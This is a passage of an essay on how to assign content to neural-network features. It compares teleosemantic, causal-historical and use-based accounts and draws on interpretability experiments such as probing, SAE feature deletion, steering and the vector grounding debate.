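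The idea of a causal chain is useful for thinking about copies. If a network learns to recognise ducks on a computer in Oslo and someone emails a copy to Austin, it seems natural that the copy inherits the original's content. Another case is less clear. Programmers take a detector of Pacific black ducks and adjust its weights using a description of an eider's colouring, without showing it any eiders. The adjusted detector recognises eiders fairly well, but it isn't obvious that its causal history connects it to eiders in the right way.

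### Selected functions and the argument for error

Most philosophers who explain content historically appeal to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they usually define a thing's function as the effect that explains why selection favoured things of that type. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and the noise did not. A heart that has stopped still has this function, because its function depends on what past hearts did, not on what it can do now. Theories that derive content from such functions are called teleosemantic.

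Applied to the horse feature, the argument for error runs as follows:

1. The feature is in the trained network because its activity on horses improved the network's output during training.
2. The effect that explains why a thing exists or persists is its function, so the feature's function is to be active when a horse is present.
3. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it.
4. When a cow at night activates the feature, no horse is present, so the feature fails to do what it is for.

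Step 4 describes a misrepresentation that does not depend on anyone's preferences about captions. Step 1 is an empirical claim about training, and step 2 is the philosophical part.

Anyone who accepts the argument has to ask what training optimised a feature for, as well as recording what the feature does. But the argument shows only that selection is one way to explain error, which measures of fit can't explain. Someone could accept its criticism of correlational labels and still prefer another account of function, or an account that doesn't rely on functions.

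The theories in this family differ over what a state represents. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Learning creates that function by giving the state control over behaviour because of what it indicates. But Dretske still required indication to be certain, and the horse feature seems never to have indicated horses with certainty, so it is unclear what training could have recruited it to do.

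On Millikan's theory, a representation need not guarantee that what it represents is so. She treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes were false alarms. In general, the content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the way it historically did. Papineau (2016) states this compactly in *Teleosemantics*. If a state R leads a consumer to do B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In an image model, R would be the feature's activity and the later layers would be the consumer.

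Neander argues instead that a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. The state's later effects do not directly determine its content.

Shea's theory drops the division into producer and consumer. This suits neural networks, whose layers are hard to separate into a part that sends messages and a part that uses them. The theory assigns functions primarily to outcomes that the whole system produces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system must produce the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and something must have stabilised the outcome. This can be natural selection, individual learning or a contribution to the organism's survival. Deliberate design is an alternative source of functions. An internal state then represents a condition if its correlation with that condition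 helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. For the image model, the outcome is a correct caption, and the horse feature's correlation with horses is part of how the model produces it.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

No neural network evolved by natural selection, so whether this account applies to them depends on whether training is similar enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that it is. It describes training as a form of artificial selection and takes the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in minimising the loss, a measure of how bad the network's outputs are. But a resemblance between training and selection is not enough to justify the comparison.

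Training usually works by gradient descent. For each weight w, the computer works out how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w_new = w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Nothing in this procedure looks much like a population, because there is only one network, with no rival versions, offspring or deaths.

Still, gradient descent is mathematically close to an idealised form of selection. Suppose we make many copies of the network, add small random changes δ to the weights of each (normally distributed, with variance σ²), and let each copy leave offspring in proportion to exp(−βL), so that a lower loss L means more offspring. A small δ changes the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient, the list of all the derivatives ∂L/∂w. The average change among the offspring is then −βσ²g, which is the same as one step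 of gradient descent with learning rate η = βσ².

Real evolution differs from that idealisation in many ways, such as the splitting of populations into species. Natural selection also needs competing variants to exist, whereas gradient descent only calculates how slightly different weights would have done. This difference may not be decisive, but it is a reason not to call gradient descent "selection" without an argument.

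The argument would have to be that teleosemantics requires things to be present because of their effects, but doesn't require a population. Training meets that requirement, since a weight grows or shrinks according to its effect on the loss. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued on other grounds that keeping some structures and losing others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces, which would cover the strengthening and pruning of connections in a brain. Many training runs also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Connections that don't help reduce the loss then fade, while the others last because the gradient keeps restoring them. This seems close enough to selection to ground functions, and Shea's version of teleosemantics, which counts learning from feedback directly, hardly depends on the analogy with evolution.

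It is harder to say whether the pressure falls on single features or only on the network as a whole. The loss measures the whole network's output, but gradient descent divides up the credit. If a weight w affects the loss only through a neuron with activity f, then

∂L/∂w = Σ (∂L/∂f)(∂f/∂w),

where the sum runs over the training images. An image on which the neuron's activity raises the loss pushes the neuron towards less activity on that image. In this respect training acts on parts more directly than natural selection, which works through the survival and reproduction of whole organisms.

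But ∂L/∂f depends on the rest of the network. Suppose one neuron is active for horses and for cows at night, and another for cows at night and for owls. Later layers can recover all three categories from the pair, so nothing in training would push the first neuron to stop responding to cows at night. That response would be useful, and "horse or cow at night" would be the right label for the neuron. Training rewards features that work well together, and these need not match existing words.

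SAE units raise a further problem because the model's training never acted on the SAE. A researcher who says an SAE unit has the function of tracking horses must mean that the corresponding direction in the model had that function before the SAE existed. That may be true, but accurately reconstructing the model's activations doesn't establish it.

### The horse feature's record in training

Suppose the 10,000 images in the earlier example were the training data, and someone could compare the loss on each image with and without the feature's activity. The figures are again invented, and they leave out how the feature's behaviour would change during training.

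| Images | Times active | Change in loss each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 950 | −0.40 | −380 |
| Cows at night | 15 | +0.60 | +9 |
| Everything else | 85 | 0 | 0 |

The feature's activity reduced the loss by 380 units on horses and increased it by 9 on cows at night, a net reduction of 371. If the feature had never responded to cows at night, it would have reduced the loss by the full 380, and training would have favored it even more strongly. If it had responded to the cows but never to horses, it would only have increased the loss, and gradient descent would have tended to remove it. So the feature persisted because of its activity on horses, while its activity on cows persisted despite increasing the loss.

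"Horse or cow at night" scored higher on F1 because F1 doesn't measure the consequences of the feature's activity. The causal-historical account uses those consequences to choose the label. If activity on each of the 15 cows had reduced the loss by 0.60 units instead of increasing it by 0.60, the total reduction would have been 389 units, and the cows would have been part of the explanation. The account would therefore have supported the longer label if the training record had been different.

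It also doesn't matter much how often the feature is active when the concept is absent. Papineau makes this point with vervet monkeys, which have a special alarm call for eagles. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of these calls. A false alarm wastes only a glance upwards, while missing an eagle can be fatal, so a monkey that calls readily may do better than a careful one. The call still means "eagle", because it helped the monkeys only when an eagle prompted it. By the same reasoning, a feature that is active mostly on fiction could represent deception, if its activity on the few deceptive passages was what lowered the loss.

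The table also shows why being shaped by an example is different from being selected to track it. The night cows shaped the feature, because each of them produced a gradient that pushed towards less activity on such images. Zebras may have shaped it more. If they activated an early version of the feature and raised the loss, training would have narrowed the feature until it ignored them. A method that estimates the influence of each training example could then correctly rank zebras near the top, although the feature does not represent zebras. "What shaped it" is therefore too loose a formula for the account, and a researcher who labelled features by influence alone would get some labels badly wrong.

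Functions can also change during training. A penguin's flippers descend from wings selected for flight, but flying is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection, which gives a sensible answer for the neuron that began by detecting "iy" and ended up detecting "do it yourself". The meaning of "recent" is less clear for a model trained first on general text and then to refuse harmful requests. A feature that once helped to predict crime stories might now help to trigger refusals, and the theory doesn't specify how many training steps must pass before the old function lapses.

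### The frog and the fly

The best-known objection to teleosemantics concerns frogs, which snap at almost anything small, dark and moving, including air-gun pellets. In the wild these things are often flies, so snapping at them feeds the frog. Some state in the frog's brain links the sight to the snap, and philosophers have proposed at least three contents for that state: "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" and "frog food".

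All three help explain why the state benefited ancestral frogs, which caught flies by responding to small, dark, moving things and got food by catching flies. Jerry Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always went together in the frog's habitat, selection could not favour one description over the other. But the choice of description determines whether a frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet.

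The horse feature has the same problem, which affects step 2 of the argument. Training favoured activity on horses by favouring activity on a certain look, something like a large four-legged outline with a long neck. If the feature represents that look, and a cow in the dark has it, then the feature represents the cow correctly.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports an analysis by Manolo Martínez, on which contents nearer the senses make a state true more often, while contents nearer the payoff make each true case worth more. The invented figures fit this pattern. If "horse-like look" covers the 950 horses and 15 night cows, it is true of 965 of the 1,050 activations, or 91.9%, with an average saving of 0.384 per true case. "Horse" is true of 90.5%, with an average saving of 0.40. The training record doesn't determine whether a label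 should maximise how often it is true or the average saving per true case.

Millikan replies that what a state represents depends on the needs of its consumer, the system that uses it. Small, dark, moving things are no use to a frog's stomach unless they are food, so the frog's state means "frog food". This also deals with the distality problem, because light on the retina doesn't feed the frog. For the image model, the reply favours "horse" over "horse-like look", since responding to the look lowered the loss only when the look belonged to a horse.

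It is difficult to decide which of the conditions behind a feature's past success belong in its content. Neander pointed out that a male hoverfly's pursuit of a female helped his lineage only if she was fertile and survived to lay eggs, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that he misrepresents whenever he chases an infertile one. In the image model, the loss fell when the image had the caption "horse", which is not quite the same as showing a horse. Millikan answers that the producer must be able to respond to signs of whatever goes into the content. This requirement would help to exclude annotators' mistakes from the content, because they leave no trace in the image, although Martínez argues that producers can often detect more than Millikan supposes.

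Neander replies that a system can only have been selected for sensitivities it had. A frog's eyes and brain do not respond to nutritional value, so the state means "something small, dark and moving". This fits the way vision scientists explain perception, and it still allows some errors, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand. But if the network's horse feature responds only to the look of a horse, its response to the cow at night is not an error, and the account loses the result that made it attractive. Critics also doubt that Neander can say the state represents the look of a thing rather than patterns of light, or pixels. Neander answers that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

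### Properties that coincided in training

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how much the two replies differ. The kimu are imaginary creatures that like a brain state that red things cause. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Avoiding the snorf is the only reason the brain state spread. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf this way", and on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski notes that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk to it.

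Something similar could easily happen in training. Suppose every horse photograph came from one agency and carried its small watermark, and a feature learned to detect the watermark. Each activation would still save 0.40 units of loss, so we could not tell from the totals whether the feature represents horses or the watermark. Researchers could test what the feature is sensitive to by, for instance, pasting the watermark onto a picture of a cow. If the feature becomes active, then on Neander's theory it represents the watermark and is correct. Millikan's theory seems to imply that it represents horses and is mistaken, because the watermark was useful only as a sign of horses. Most interpretability researchers would probably call it a watermark detector, which is the right description for predicting when it activates.

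Cappelen and Dever raise the same difficulty about a network trained to detect stop signs. Training shows only that the network responds to some property that most of the positive examples had and most of the negative ones lacked. Changes to an image too small for people to notice can make the network fail, which suggests that the property isn't "being a stop sign". Calling the failure a misclassification already assumes that the network is a stop-sign detector. They add that two networks can learn from the same data and then classify new cases differently, so even a complete list of the training data would not determine what a feature responds to.

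Another kind of coincidence arises if the training data contained no cows at night. Then "horse" and "horse or cow at night" cover the same past activations, and training never penalised the feature for responding to a cow. A sceptic can say that responses to new cows and to new horses are equally by-products of past success. Millikan answers that the content comes from whatever explains that success, not from any rule that happens to fit the past cases. Each activation helped because the image showed a horse, and "or a cow at night" adds nothing to that explanation. This is a fair reply to the disjunction, but it assumes that the content is "horse" rather than "horse-like look", so it does not settle the frog's problem.

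### Accepting more than one content

Bergman proposes that the frog's state has several contents, each resting on a real fact about the state's history. "Small, dark, moving thing" reflects what the frog can discriminate, and "frog food" explains why it snaps. The candidates are few and orderly, and nobody thinks the state represents pellets or distant helicopters. But philosophers who have thought hard about the case disagree even about what a correct theory should say, and Bergman takes this as evidence that no single content is the correct one.

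The argument from disagreement is not very strong, since philosophers also disagree about questions that surely have answers. Bergman has also withdrawn part of the original case. The 2021 paper compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of words like "bald", which doesn't stop people from using them, but *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) concludes that the two are probably different phenomena. Bergman instead tests whether an indeterminate theory can meet the requirements for a theory of content, such as allowing for error and making sense of behaviour, and finds no special obstacle.

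Another way to choose is to judge theories, as *How Frogs See the World* proposes, by how well the contents they assign fit the best scientific explanations of an animal's behaviour, rather than by intuition. But for the horse feature, this test may well support both labels. "Horse-like look" explains when the feature is active, and "horse" explains why training kept it and why later layers raise the probability of the caption "horse".

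Bergman's position causes fairly few problems for labelling, since a researcher can report both contents and say what each is for. But it rules out a single verdict on errors. Responding to the cow at night is a mistake if the feature's job is to track horses but correct if its job is to track a certain look, and the training history supports both descriptions. Bergman argues that the indeterminacy shrinks when a state takes part in inference along with many others, as human beliefs do. Whether a feature in a language model is more like a belief or the state that makes a frog snap depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

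## Accounts based on use: what the rest of the network does with a feature

On the use-based account, the horse feature represents horses only if later layers use its activity as a sign of a horse, for instance by raising the probability of the caption "horse". If someone cut the feature's outgoing connections after training, its activity record and origin would stay the same, but it would no longer represent anything. Millikan's theory also centers on the consumer of a representation, but it is based on what the consumer needed in the past, whereas a purely use-based account is based only on what the later layers do now. Anyone with a copy of the weights can test that.

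The account also explains why a label for the neuron that promotes the word "John" seems so deficient if it leaves that word out. Passages about a password cracker and passages about the fourth Gospel have little in common except that the neuron makes "John" more likely to come next in both.

### Information, usable information and use

Baker and colleagues sort scientific talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about horses represents horses. Level 2 adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that other parts of the system could use. Signals from the retina, for example, contain the information needed to recognise an object, but no simple readout can extract its identity from them. At Level 3, the state must actually affect what the system does. When someone judges the overall drift of a field of moving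 dots, many of their neurons carry information about the direction of single dots, but perhaps only some of them influence the judgement. Interfering with one area of the visual cortex changes monkeys' judgements of direction, which is part of the evidence that this area represents motion.

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of project. An engineer who wants to train a new classifier on a model's activations needs only Level 2. But a researcher who uses a label to explain a model's answer is making a Level 3 claim, even if all the evidence for the label comes from Level 1.

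Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as finding the concepts a system is using, and rejects the habit of calling any internal pattern of activity a representation. He argues that identifying the active concept is still not enough, because a system with an active "earthquake" feature may be registering that an earthquake has happened or pursuing one as a goal. The difference matters a great deal for safety.

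### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests. Harding splits a network at some layer, so that the first part turns an input s into an activation vector h(s) and the second part turns h(s) into an output. The researcher also specifies a task and a measure of how good each output is. Harding then gives three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular or plural:

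1. **Information.** The activations carry information about Z.
2. **Use.** The network uses that information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

The test for information relies on a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict Z from h(s). If L is the probe's average loss on new inputs, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

where I is mutual information and H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

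To test for use, we remove the information about Z, leave everything else in place, and check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change to h(s) must make every plausible probe for Z less certain while barely affecting probes for other properties. The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Removing information about number should bring the two words closer to 50% each. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output might be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had been using number.

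To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the information instead of removing it. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a proposed explanation is that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher would test this by changing the activations until the probes classified the word as a noun. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word. Nobody can check every probe or hold every other property fixed, and Harding presents the tests as an ideal that real experiments approximate.

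In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes a similar set of conditions without a separate one for misrepresentation. A state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman illustrates what the last condition excludes with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker's behaviour depends on the streets but not on the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

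### Information that networks carry without using it

These conditions matter because experiments suggest that networks don't use all the information they carry. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks' activations with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Results for singular and plural nouns were similar.

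Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When networks trained on the ordinary data started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%. The experiment shows that a property can be easy to recover even when the training task gave the network no reason to encode it. It doesn't quite show that the networks ignored tense, because Ravichander and colleagues did not remove the information and measure the effect.

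Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention connection between a closing bracket and its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4.

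The network may still have used depth. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the deleted directions help determine which bracket the attention connection selects. When deleting information has no effect, this shows only that the network did not need it in that form at that point.

Large language models also seem to contain correct answers that they don't give. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap for yes/no questions about cause and effect, where the activations encode the answer that the evidence supports but the model gives the common-sense answer. The size of the gap varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts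 in Language Models* (2026), directions that encode relations between broader and narrower concepts also controlled the model's choice of words fairly well in two Llama models but only weakly in Qwen3 14B, although probes often recovered the relations from Qwen too.

Some of these findings may reflect the probes more than the models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that a probe could read a list of Othello moves from a model's activations and compute the board position itself, even if the model never did. Probe results therefore need support from interventions.

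### Deleting a feature and steering with it

The simplest intervention on an SAE unit is to set it to zero, which researchers write as do(z_i = 0). This changes the activation vector x to

x − z_i × (row i of W_dec).

In the earlier example, unit 4,012 was active with value 3, so deleting it means subtracting three times its decoder row and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Any change in the output is then due to that subtraction.

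Steering means adding a feature's direction instead. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of AI assistants, uses the rule

x + α × m × (row i of W_dec),

where m is the highest value the feature reached in a large body of text and α is 2 or −2. The procedure applies this at every token while the model answers twelve fixed prompts about its identity, assigned roles and stories, and characterises the feature by how the answers change.

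Deletion on ordinary inputs is more direct evidence for a claim about use than steering is, because it shows what a feature contributes where it is already active. Steering shows what the feature can do, but twice the highest observed value is well outside its usual range, so the effects may include some that never occur in normal operation. Steering can also miss effects if the push is too weak. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that features differ in how much steering they need to change behaviour, and that this partly depends on how crowded the surrounding decoder directions are. In deeper layers, the required amount exceeded the largest amount tested.

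A feature's effects sometimes match the inputs that activate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and recorded which SAE features responded. It then steered with the same features and measured braking. Features that responded more strongly to an edit tended to cause more braking.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

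Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, label features without running the model on any text. They treat each SAE unit as a pair of vectors. The encoder column determines what activates the unit, and the decoder row is what the unit adds to the model's activations. They compare each vector with the model's own vocabulary:

input scores = (encoder column i) × W_Eᵀ

output scores = norm(decoder row i) × W_U

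W_E holds each token's initial vector. W_U is the matrix that converts the model's final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. "Norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before this conversion. A high input score means the token's vector tends to activate the unit, and a high output score means the unit pushes the model towards producing the token.

Every unit has ten highest-scoring tokens, so Liu and Deng needed a way to tell a meaningful list from a random one. They required the top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores to be concentrated on a few tokens. One unit that passed all three tests promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On the output side, an average of 24.0% of units passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

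These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. With looser cutoffs about half of the Gemma units pass, and with stricter ones about 10% do. The pattern across layers varies less with the cutoffs. In Gemma, units pass most often in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, early units often pass on the input side but almost never on the output side. More than half of the units in its last layer pass on the output side.

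To check that the output scores predict real effects, Liu and Deng deleted up to 100 passing units in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each with a control unit from the same layer that failed all three tests, had a decoder row of nearly the same length and was active at the same point in the same text. They then measured how much each deletion changed the logit of the passing unit's top token. Deleting the passing unit had a larger effect than deleting the control in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing units and no more than about 0.13 for controls. Lowering a token's logit by 0.8 cuts its odds against a token with an unchanged logit by a factor of 2.2.

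This comparison favours the passing units, because it uses their top token and not the control's. But deleting the passing units also changed the model's predictions across the whole vocabulary far more, so the choice of token doesn't fully explain the difference. The experiment tests only what a unit contributes to later layers, not whether the input scores correctly identify what activates it.

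Many units that promote no recognisable group of words still have a use. In each transformer layer, attention determines which earlier tokens supply information to the current one. Liu and Deng identified units whose decoder rows should strongly affect which earlier tokens the next layer selects. Deleting these units changed the attention pattern more than deleting matched controls did in 93–100% of pairs. A list of output words would be a poor label for such a unit, because it helps the model find information elsewhere in the text.

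### A feature with two labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary labels, written from the passages that most activate a feature, with two kinds of output-based label. For one kind, a language model described the tokens with the highest and lowest output scores. For the other, the researchers raised the feature's value on 32 random prompts, and the language model described the tokens whose logits changed most. Both kinds take little compute and work even for features that seem never to activate. For some of those features, the output-based labels helped find inputs that did activate them.

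They tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right, and sentences that should not. In the output test, a language model was given only the label and had to pick out text generated while steering with that feature from text generated while steering with two others. Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and output-based labels on the output test. For one set of Gemma-2 features, ordinary labels passed the output test 49% of the time and output-based labels about 55–57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

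One of their features is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the word "war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The two labels give different verdicts on when the feature is mistaken. Suppose it is active just before the missing word in both of these invented sentences:

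| Text so far | Actual next word | If it means "business competition" | If it means "'war' comes next" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two airlines began a price | war | correct | correct |
| The two airlines cut fares to win | customers | correct | error |

Deleting the feature would help choose between these labels. If deletion lowers the logit of "war" by a similar amount in both sentences, the feature promotes that word fairly directly. If the logit falls only after "price", later layers are combining the feature with others, and "business competition" may better describe what it contributes. A researcher who had only the ordinary label would not know to run this test, and would probably be surprised when steering with a "business competition" feature produced text about war.

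### Effects that vary with the context

Deleting one feature often has different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deleted features of three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how all the logits changed. The changes from deleting a given feature rarely all lay along one direction, as they would if the feature always promoted the same words.

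Some of the features studied were "value-like", associated with stored facts such as the country a city belongs to. Their effects were more often organised, though usually along several directions. Others were "pointer-like", associated with operations such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and copying what followed it. The effects of these features were mostly scattered, which makes sense because the word the model has to copy is different in every prompt.

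A use-based label doesn't have to be a list of promoted words, which would be useless for a pointer-like feature. The label could be "copy what followed this sequence last time," which also describes what later layers do with the feature. Such a label goes well beyond the measured effects, though, and the researcher needs many contexts to find the pattern.

### When effects fit several contents

A feature's effects alone can't settle what it represents. In the driving model, separate features respond to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, and all of them cause braking. If braking were the only evidence, they would all get the label "reason to brake", even though they differ in what activates them. Harding and Yetman therefore each require information as well as use, and a use-based account that dropped the information requirement would be much less plausible.

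Considering a feature's inputs as well as its effects narrows down what it could represent, but does not always leave one answer. As with the frog, "horse" and "horse-like look" both fit what activates the horse feature and how it affects the caption. If the feature also promoted "hooves" and "stable" when the model described the scene, "horse" would explain more of what the later layers do, although a determined sceptic could say that those layers merely associate the words with the look.

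A related problem is that almost none of the early Llama units directly promote a recognisable group of words, and their influence on the output passes through many later layers. A researcher can still measure that influence by deleting the units, but the result depends on every layer in between. If a feature helps detect edges, which help detect legs, which help produce the caption "horse", deleting it may change the caption without giving any reason to call the feature "horse". It seems better to describe early features by their effect on the next layer or two.

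Content that depends on use also changes when the later layers change. Suppose a company retrains only those layers, so that the image model gives every large animal the caption "animal". The horse feature is still active on exactly the same images, but it now promotes the same caption as the cow feature. A strict use-based account implies that it no longer represents horses in particular. Some people will find that odd, but the old label would mislead someone trying to explain the retrained model.

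### What makes a use mistaken

Accounts based on use can naturally describe the case of the cow at night. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state misrepresents when its effects would be appropriate if some absent thing were present, as when a hand grasps at an object that isn't there. In this case, the horse feature has the effects appropriate to a horse even though no horse is present.

They also distinguish misrepresentation from misuse, in which a state carries accurate information but the rest of the system responds to it wrongly, as with the image-flipping glasses. But misuse is hard to identify on a strict use-based account. Suppose a feature is active on all horses and nothing else, and the later layers always respond by promoting the caption "zebra". The feature might represent horses and be misused by the later layers, or it might represent zebras and nearly always be wrong. The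 later layers do the same thing in either case, so calling it misuse requires some other reason to think the feature represents horses.

Both "appropriate" and "misuse" assume a standard of success, and the list of effects doesn't contain one. Yetman would loosen the connection between representation and success, because a person who holds a map of Toronto upside down reliably gets lost but still has a map of Toronto. That seems right about maps, but a mapmaker settled what the map shows before anyone misread it. Nobody settled in advance what a network's feature represents, so the example doesn't show that a feature could keep its content if the rest of the network systematically misused it.

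In Harding's account, the researcher stipulates the task. If the task is to name the species in a photograph, and correcting the activations for the cow at night improves the caption, the feature misrepresented the cow. But the same activity may cause no failure if the task is to warn drivers about large animals. This approach requires no knowledge of the model's history, and an auditor can state the task openly so that others can dispute it. The drawback is that whether the feature is in error depends on what the auditor wants from the model.

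A less personal standard is how well the model performs now. One can test this by deleting the horse feature on new photographs and comparing the model's loss with and without it. The historical account relies on a similar comparison for the training images. If the feature reduces the loss on horses and increases it on cows at night, that supports "horse", whatever happened in training. But the test requires choosing a loss. Choosing the developer's training loss means relying on history again. Choosing a loss to fit whatever the model does well brings back the disjunction problem, because the model would score slightly better under a rule that accepted "horse" as the caption for a cow at night.

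A system that acts and then responds to the results may supply its own standard for when a feature is mistaken. A coding agent that runs its program, receives an error message and revises the code is testing its own success as it operates. If a feature led the agent to treat an unsorted list as sorted, and the agent changed course after the program failed, its own behaviour would mark the feature's activity as a mistake. A model that captions one photograph and stops gets no such feedback, so the standard for its features has to come from its users or its training.

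## Whether training on text can make a feature represent the world

If only training can set the standard for when a feature is mistaken, then what the feature represents depends on what training rewarded. Language models learn mostly from text, and philosophers who accept historical accounts disagree about what training on text selects for. A feature that is active on passages about Paris might represent the word "Paris", what people say about Paris, or the city itself.

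Testing the feature on paraphrases such as "the French capital" can rule out the first label. The other two are harder to separate, because even a false statement about Paris is about the city. The difference is clearer for features that carry a claim. Suppose a feature is active on certain city names and leads the model to call those cities capitals. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that few people have heard the news, and that nobody retrains the model. Three labels for the feature then give different verdicts:

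| Feature active on | "City people mention most with its country" | "City people believe is the capital" | "Capital city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | correct | correct | correct |
| Sydney | correct | error | error |
| Warsaw, after the move | correct | correct | error |

The second row is based on the assumption that writers mention Sydney more often than Canberra, although most people know that Canberra is Australia's capital. Under either of the first two labels, the feature is working properly when it helps the model give a false answer about Poland.

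### The Vector Grounding Problem

Many writers doubt that a model trained only on text can represent anything other than text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and, Bender and Koller argue, has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital.

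Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they revised and published in a journal in 2026, ask how a network's vectors could refer to things in the world without depending on people to interpret them. They answer that a feature represents something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing, through some chain of causes.
2. A process of selection, such as evolution or training, kept the feature because the system's use of that information helped it succeed. This gives the feature the function of carrying the information.

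The first condition is easy to meet, because the people who write the text deal with the world, and the world affects what they write. The causal connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know only from what others have said or written.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give internal states "ultimate" functions that involve the world. Neither condition requires senses or a body, so on this view a model can represent the world without a camera, and having one isn't enough. A system that learns to match pictures with captions, for example, may only be linking one set of vectors to another.

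### Rewarding accurate answers

Their first argument concerns what happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers usually go on to tune it using people's preferences between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores become the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model from the pairs themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare answers only for accuracy, and argue roughly as follows:

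1. Tuning strengthens or preserves internal states that help the model give the answers the judges prefer.
2. The judges prefer answers that are accurate.
3. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so states that carry information about the world help the model give those answers.
4. Tuning therefore selects these states for carrying that information, and they acquire the function of doing so.

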